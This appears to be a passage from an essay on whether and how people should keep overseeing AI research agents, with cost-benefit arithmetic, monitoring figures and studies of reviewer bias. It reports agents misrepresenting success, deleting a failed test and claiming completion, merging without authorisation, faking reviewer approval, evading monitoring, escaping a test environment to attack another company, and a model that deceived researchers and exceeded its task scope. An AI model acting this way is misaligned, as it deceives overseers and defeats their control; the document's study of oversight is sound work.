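Interventions would fall by half whether the agent had improved or people had stopped paying attention. To find out which had happened, the company could have someone thoroughly re-examine 200 of the tasks that people approved. About 4 would contain errors if the agent had improved, compared with about 14 if people had stopped paying attention.

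Chan and colleagues propose doing something similar routinely, by recording how people reviewed each piece of AI work, what defects it had and when each defect was found. Simply comparing closely reviewed work with the rest would be misleading, though, because people tend to look hardest at risky changes, which may have more defects even if the review was useful.

Visible activity isn't good evidence of attention. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants overseeing AI agents ran tests and inspected the output, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed a hidden defect. They were about equally confident on every task, even though they were much better at finding the defects in some tasks than in others.

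The agents' training may also make people intervene less often. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) warns that if developers treat approval as a sign of success, a system can learn to produce confident summaries and oversimplified plans that are easy to skim. People would then approve more of its work whether or not the work had improved.

Even if agents do need less help, the remaining interventions may be the valuable ones. For example, 30 interventions that each prevent a week of wasted training are worth more than 60 that each save an hour.

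### When the evidence would be strong enough

Suppose a laboratory wants to claim that people no longer improve its agents' repairs to failed data pipelines. I would accept the claim if all of the following were true:

- In a randomised comparison on a representative sample of failures, the whole confidence interval for the team's advantage lies below a margin that the laboratory chose beforehand.
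- The people were experienced and worked with the agents in the best way the laboratory knew, while the AI working alone had full instructions and suitable tools.
- The override log shows that people spoil at least as many repairs as they fix, even though they still catch most of the faults that the laboratory plants to check their attention.
- Independent judges and the faults discovered over the next few months support the same conclusion.
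- A second comparison on new failures gives a similar result.

If the AI matches the team only when the laboratory also spends the person's pay on compute for it, the laboratory has shown that the person isn't worth the cost. That is a weaker claim than that the person no longer helps. Fewer human interventions or a perfect benchmark score wouldn't be enough to establish either claim.

Even this evidence would cover only ordinary failures. If one repair in 10,000 goes disastrously wrong, a set of 2,200 tasks has only about a 20% chance of including even one such case.

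## Keeping people in AI research when they no longer improve the output

The main reason to keep people in AI research after tests show that they no longer improve its ordinary results is to guard against rare disasters. People contribute ideas, code and corrections, but they also look for work that shouldn't go ahead and stop it. The quality of the output shows how useful their contributions are, but a failure that happens once in 5,000 tasks barely affects the average. Someone who contributes little can therefore still be valuable for preventing such failures.

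Contributing to the work and checking it call for different behaviour. A contributor who sees a clumsy function that works may rewrite it and risk breaking it. Someone who is only checking would leave it alone. If one reviewer does both jobs, a company that measures only average quality will notice the broken functions, remove the reviewer, and lose the check as well.

### What a check is worth

Reviewing a piece of AI work is worth the cost when

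p × c × H > k + d,

where p is the chance that the work contains a serious fault, c is the chance that the reviewer catches it in time, H is the harm this avoids, k is what the reviewer costs and d is the cost of the delay. If the reviewer also spoils good work, the expected loss from that belongs on the right-hand side too. In the earlier review formula, c covered errors of every kind. Here it covers only serious faults, and a reviewer may be much better or worse at catching those.

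Suppose agents make 10,000 changes a year to the code that a laboratory uses to train its models, and engineers review every one. An ordinary fault wastes $500 of computing. A serious fault, such as one that silently corrupts the training data, ruins $20 million of work. The agents introduce one serious fault in every 5,000 changes, and the engineers catch only 30% of them. The engineers also correct 100 ordinary faults a year but introduce 200 new ones. Each review costs $100 in pay and $100 in delay.

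| Per year | AI alone | With review |
|---|---|---|
| Changes with an ordinary fault | 300 | 400 |
| Cost of ordinary faults | $150,000 | $200,000 |
| Serious faults that get through, on average | 2 | 1.4 |
| Cost of serious faults, on average | $40 million | $28 million |
| Cost of review and delay | 0 | $2 million |
| Total | $40.15 million | $30.2 million |

Review by the engineers raises the share of changes with an ordinary fault from 3% to 4%, so average quality is now higher when the AI works alone. The laboratory should still keep the engineers, because their review saves it about $10 million a year. Per change, review is worth 0.0002 × 0.3 × $20 million = $1,200 and costs $205, including $5 for the extra ordinary faults. The laboratory could do better still by letting the engineers stop a change but not rewrite it.

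The answer depends heavily on c. If the engineers caught 5% of serious faults instead of 30%, a review would be worth $200, slightly less than it costs. c should count only the faults that every other safeguard would have missed. If an AI reviewer looked first and removed nine in ten of the serious faults, the engineers' review of what remained would be worth only $120 per change, and the laboratory should drop it. If the AI reviewer missed the same faults as the agents, it would remove few of them, and the engineers' review would keep most of its value.

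A clean record gives little information about p. Even after 10,000 changes without a disaster, p could plausibly be as high as 3 in 10,000, which is more than the example assumes.

*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real sessions with coding agents and found severe cases of misrepresented success and of evading monitoring, each in about 2% of them. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert, then reported that it had converted the tests. Others merged changes without authorisation, or falsely claimed that reviewing agents had approved their work.

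At a rate of 2%, if a reviewer catches half of such cases and each would have done $1,000 of damage, a review is worth $10, or about six minutes of an engineer's time at $100 an hour. If each would have done $50,000 of damage, a review is worth $500, or five hours. The sessions came from a public collection and from work at Transluce, which published the study, so the rate inside AI companies may differ. A reviewer who relies on the agent's own account of its work will also catch few of these cases (a low c).

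### When a person's involvement is meaningful

A company can keep a person in the process in name while c falls to zero. We can call someone's involvement meaningful if they meet four conditions:

- They understand the work well enough to disagree with the AI.
- They have time to examine it.
- They have the authority to stop it.
- They sometimes change the outcome.

Time is often the first of these to be lost. The reviewers of GitHub's port to Rust had far more code than they could read carefully. According to The Decoder, human code review is already the bottleneck at Anthropic, so the company has a reason to shorten it.

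An engineer's authority to reject changes can be purely formal. If the engineer has to explain every rejection to a manager who is waiting for the release, they will soon learn to reject very few.

A long run of approvals may mean that the work is sound or that the reviewer isn't paying attention, and planting faults is the simplest way to tell which. Changing the outcome isn't enough either, because someone who rejected one change in ten at random would do that. At least some of the reviewer's interventions must prevent a real fault.

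People can be meaningfully involved in one part of a job and hardly at all in another. Anthropic's economic researchers analysed coding sessions with Claude and found that people made about 70% of the planning decisions, such as what to build and what counts as finished, but only about 20% of the decisions about how to carry out the plan. This division is sensible if the main danger is building the wrong thing, but it offers little protection against a command that erases a database, because the agent chooses the commands.

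Users also give up some of their checks voluntarily. *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice*, a study by Anthropic researchers, found that as users of the company's coding tool gained experience, they more often let the agent run with every action approved automatically. The longest sessions also grew, from under 25 minutes to over 45 within three months. It is unclear from the approval settings whether experienced users had learned which tasks are safe to leave to the agent or had grown complacent.

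### Fifty transcripts a week

Anthropic's oversight of its own agents is a good test of these conditions because the company has published figures for it. According to Anthropic, its agents made more than a billion decisions in a month, its monitoring flagged about 100,000 transcripts (records of what an agent did) a week, and about 50 a week went to human review. A Korean account of the same publication, 박정환's *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), adds that automated monitors covered all of the agents' actions in August and blocked 0.002%. About 30,000 agents were running at once on the most heavily used internal platform alone.

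Nobody could supervise this much activity directly. If a person spent ten minutes on each flagged transcript, 100,000 of them would take about 16,700 hours, or a week's work for more than 400 people. With fifty transcripts, two or three people could spend two hours on each, so the reviewers probably have enough time for the cases they see.

Human reviewers read one in 2,000 flagged transcripts. If the automated system wrongly dismissed one in 1,000, about 100 transcripts a week containing serious misbehaviour would go unread, twice as many as people read in total. Automated monitors also do most of the blocking. If the 0.002% block rate applies to a billion decisions a month, the monitors block about 20,000 of them, or roughly 90 for every transcript that a person reviews.

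It's harder to tell whether the reviewers meet the other conditions. They may understand the transcripts very well, since the company can give its most puzzling cases to its best people. Their authority depends partly on when they read the transcripts. Once an agent has finished, they can't prevent what it did, but they may still be able to suspend similar agents or tighten the monitoring. The number of reviews doesn't show how often the reviewers changed anything.

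The 50 reviews are best understood as an audit of the monitoring software. This can be valuable, but the auditors also need to see some of the transcripts the software dismissed. Random sampling provides only limited assurance. If a person read 300 randomly chosen dismissed transcripts and found nothing serious, they could be 95% confident only that fewer than 1% of all dismissed transcripts were serious, which could still mean almost 1,000 a week.

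Planting known misbehaviour tests the software more efficiently. If a laboratory plants 100 examples and 60 reach a reviewer, it learns from a week's work that the software catches about 60% of such examples. 박정환 lists the detection rate for known misbehaviour among the things outsiders would need to verify Anthropic's figures, along with independent red-teaming, in which outsiders try to get past the monitors. Planted examples can include only the kinds of misbehaviour that somebody has thought of, so the laboratory still needs random sampling.

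### Confirmation bias

Even a reviewer with plenty of time may look mainly for evidence that the AI is right. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat et al., 2025) studies this problem in scalable oversight, the search for ways people can reliably judge AI systems more capable than themselves. Supervisors usually know that the system is right most of the time, so they start out believing its answer. People tend to notice evidence for what they already believe and discount evidence against it, so further checking can make them more confident in a wrong answer.

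In the first of two experiments, 192 people answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and the grammar of the invented language Lojban. They recorded their own answer, questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 for as long as they liked, then answered again. Each person received three questions that the model had answered correctly beforehand and one it had answered wrongly.

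People alone got 55% right and the model got 75%. After talking to the model, people got 71%, which was much better than working alone but worse than always accepting the model's original answer. They gave the right answer in 72 of the 192 cases in which the model had been wrong, so c was about 38%. To end up at 71%, they must have rejected about 18% of its right answers. These two rates put the break-even point at about 68%, below the model's 75%.

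The 38% overstates how well participants checked the model. In 20 of the 72 cases behind it, the model happened to support the right answer during the conversation, so people had no error to detect. In another 12, they had made a slip, broken the rules, already known the answer or learned nothing useful. Only the other 40 people, about 21% of those who faced a wrong answer, caught the model in a contradiction or worked out the truth by questioning it. Telling half of the participants about a £6 bonus for effective questioning made no significant difference.

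Recchia and colleagues also tested a remedy in which half of the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. Their accuracy was 73%, against 69% for the others, a difference too small to establish an overall benefit. But they were clearly more accurate when the model was wrong, which is what matters in a check for serious faults. Their stated probabilities, though, were less accurate overall. A laboratory might reasonably accept slightly worse judgement on ordinary cases in return for catching more of the dangerous ones.

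In the second experiment, people researched a GPT-4 model's answers online and became more confident in them, even when the answers were wrong. This undermines the assumption that someone who has researched an answer has checked it.

An earlier experiment by Bowman and colleagues had been more encouraging, since people talking to a model beat both the model alone and unaided people. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed its data and found that people who exchanged more than one message with the model did worse on questions of factual knowledge. Much of the earlier success may have come from people answering when they knew the answer and deferring to the model otherwise. That works only while people know things the model doesn't, and there are fewer such things with each new model.

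The participants were members of the public who spent about seven minutes on each question, and the models are very old. An AI researcher examining a training run has far more relevant knowledge and can run tests. But today's models make fewer and subtler errors, which tends to lower c. Laboratories would have to measure c for their own staff to know which effect is larger.

### Losing the skill to check

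People may also get worse at catching faults because they no longer do the work themselves. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues reported in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology* on 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find growths during colonoscopies. In procedures done without AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, 28.4% of the time before the centres introduced AI and 22.4% afterwards. The study wasn't randomised, so a change in patients or workload could explain part of the fall.

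A randomised experiment on programmers also supports this, although it concerns learning a skill more than losing one. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, published in 2026, Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers learn an unfamiliar software library, some with an AI assistant and some without. The AI group did not finish faster by a statistically significant margin, and averaged 50% on a later quiz about the library, compared with 67% for the others. The gap was largest on finding faults in code, the skill a reviewer of AI work needs most. Participants who asked the assistant to explain things retained more than those who had it write the code.

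Neither study followed AI researchers, and reviewing good work is a kind of practice. But a laboratory can protect against skill loss cheaply. Suppose the engineers in the training-code example spend half a day each week programming without AI. That raises the pay for each review from $100 to about $111. If the practice keeps c at 30% instead of letting it slip to 25%, it adds $200 to the value of each review. The laboratory would have to accept that the practice sessions produce little, which is difficult for managers who judge staff by output.

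New recruits pose a harder problem. Today's senior researchers learned to judge experiments by running hundreds of them. If agents run all the experiments from now on, the next generation will need another way to learn this, and nobody yet knows whether watching agents is enough.

### Two decisions to stop

People at OpenAI changed the course of its research twice in 2026 by stopping something. In July, they began a two-week pause in reinforcement learning after a swarm of the company's agents broke out of a testing environment and attacked the AI company Hugging Face (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*).

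According to OpenAI, some research resumed during the pause under stronger controls, while staff strengthened the research environments, deliberately attacked them to find weaknesses, and extended the monitoring. The pause slowed one project and also changed how the company used its chips. Until 6 August, most of the computing for reinforcement-learning experiments on Astra-class models went to runs meant to test safety and security improvements.

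The second decision came in September, when OpenAI cancelled the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. Gangwar (2026) reports in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* that the model had tried to deceive researchers and to act beyond the scope of its tasks. In Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, OpenAI's head of safety, Saachi Jain, says the model did worse than its predecessor in two evaluations, which tested whether it stayed within its authorised scope and how it reported what it had done. Ray (2026) reports in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

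GPT-6.1 Astra was supposed to be much better at handling tasks without human help, so cancelling it may well have made OpenAI's results worse on a measure such as unaided success. If the cancellation was valuable, it was only because people were acting as a check.

Both decisions seem to meet the conditions for meaningful involvement. The people had evidence they could understand, enough time to consider it and the authority to stop, and the outcome changed. The decisions don't prove that the final step needed a person, since a program could have applied the rule "don't release a model that scores worse than its predecessor at staying within its authorised scope". But somebody had to decide that this test mattered, and to stick to it when the result meant losing a product. Leaving the July decision to the agents would also have been odd, since they had caused the problem.

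The pause also shows the limits of such a check. It began only after agents had done damage outside the company. When OpenAI restricted its Astra models in August, about 85% of the computing this freed went to other models. The total for that kind of training was almost unchanged, so people had redirected the research much more than they had slowed it.

### How much approval to keep

Competition makes every form of human control harder to sustain, partly because a company doesn't pay for all the harm it causes. The laboratory in the example bore the whole $20 million loss. If customers and strangers had borne $18 million of that, a review would still be worth $1,200 to everyone combined, but only $120 to the laboratory, which pays $205 for it. A self-interested laboratory would drop the review. Its rivals could then ship sooner by doing the same, and delay would become more expensive for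 anyone who kept reviewing.

The simplest policy is to remove people wherever they add nothing, and the case for it is persuasive for ordinary work with limited consequences. Many studies have found false overrides. A reviewer who approves everything protects nobody, and colleagues may take fewer precautions because they believe someone is checking. Where serious faults are possible, people should count as adding nothing only if p × c × H is small, which a comparison of average quality doesn't show.

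Companies will readily adopt this policy, and competition will push them to adopt it too early. They see the savings immediately and the disasters only later. If a laboratory makes 1,000 changes a year and one in every 5,000 has a serious fault, it has an 82% chance of avoiding a disaster in its first year without review. After such a year, it could easily conclude that the reviewers had been useless.

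Another policy keeps human approval for a few large decisions, such as starting a major training run, giving agents access to new systems or releasing a model. The value-of-review rule supports this policy because the stakes of each decision are high. If there is a 1% chance that a release would do $2 billion of harm, and a 50% chance that a review would reveal the problem, the company should be willing to spend up to $10 million on the review, including the cost of delay. It can also justify giving the reviewers weeks to do their work.

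The main objection to having people approve only the large decisions is that these rest on thousands of small ones. Someone approving a release may depend on tests that agents wrote, ran and summarised, and can disagree with the recommendation only if they have other evidence. Agents can also do harm between approvals, as when OpenAI's agents compromised its infrastructure during research. Approval at a few points therefore works best when people also choose some of the tests and look at the raw results.

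Frequent launches leave less time for such work. Gangwar notes that OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two other GPT-6 models in September, with GPT-6.1 Astra due the next month. When releases are weeks apart, a company that spends a month on a review can lose its place among the leaders. The cancellation shows that a company will sometimes accept that risk, but a laboratory that had already fallen behind might find it much harder to do so.

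Another option is to have AI review AI while people audit the system, as Anthropic largely does with its agents. Only this policy can cover a billion decisions a month. AI reviewers don't get tired and can read everything. But if they are versions of the same model as the agents, adding a second or third may catch few additional faults. Models are also becoming harder to monitor, which lowers c for both human and AI reviewers.

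The quality of the audit is then decisive, but the audit is also the part most likely to be cut back to save money, because the agents work just as well without it. Outside auditors are less likely to go along with such cuts, but they depend on the company for access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on Anthropic's own report, and Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions.

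Competition also limited what the public could learn from METR's November assessment. Anthropic redacted information that might help its rivals, though METR could disclose whether its findings depended on the redacted details. Anthropic plans to bring in independent evaluators with access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. That access would help them understand the work, but they would have the authority to stop it only if a law or contract granted it.

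The most demanding policy is to slow development to a pace at which people can understand it. If agents produce 50 important findings a week and researchers can understand only five, within a year people will be making decisions about systems built on more than 2,000 findings they haven't understood. Mathematicians can put off understanding a proof once Lean has verified it, but AI researchers have no equivalent guarantee that a new training method is safe.

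Support for slowing down grew within the industry in 2026. In September, Amodei called on the leading companies to coordinate a slowdown. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) describes Anthropic's oversight figures as a step towards making such a slowdown possible. 박정환 reports that 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies had signed a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to deliberately control the pace of automated AI development.

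OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. Kahn reports that Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, and that he describes the challenge as automating research "in a way that keeps people a part of the continued improvement process".

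Pachocki also says the strongest argument for continuing to train much smarter models quickly is the need to build defences against dangerous AI. Kahn objects that this is circular, since the answer to powerful AI becomes more powerful AI. The argument can still hold if other developers would build the dangerous systems anyway, but it justifies speed only to the extent that the faster research goes into defence. In one week of July, Anthropic spent 6% of its AI R&D computing on safety research. Within the part of the R&D that AI led, the share was 12%. These figures are limited evidence because they cover one company for one week and may exclude some defensive work, but they don't show a research programme directed mainly at safety.

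Competition also undermines a slowdown more than it does the other policies, because a company that slows alone may lose its lead. Less than two months after Amodei's call, METR reported that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed. Amodei asked for a coordinated slowdown, so this isn't necessarily hypocritical, but it shows that a call for restraint changes little by itself.

Coordination requires companies to verify that their rivals have slowed. Anthropic argues that computing is among the easiest inputs to verify, which makes it a natural thing to limit. OpenAI's experience in August suggests that the limit would have to cover all of a laboratory's computing. If it covered only the most dangerous model, researchers would move the chips to the next one, and findings would keep arriving faster than people could understand them.
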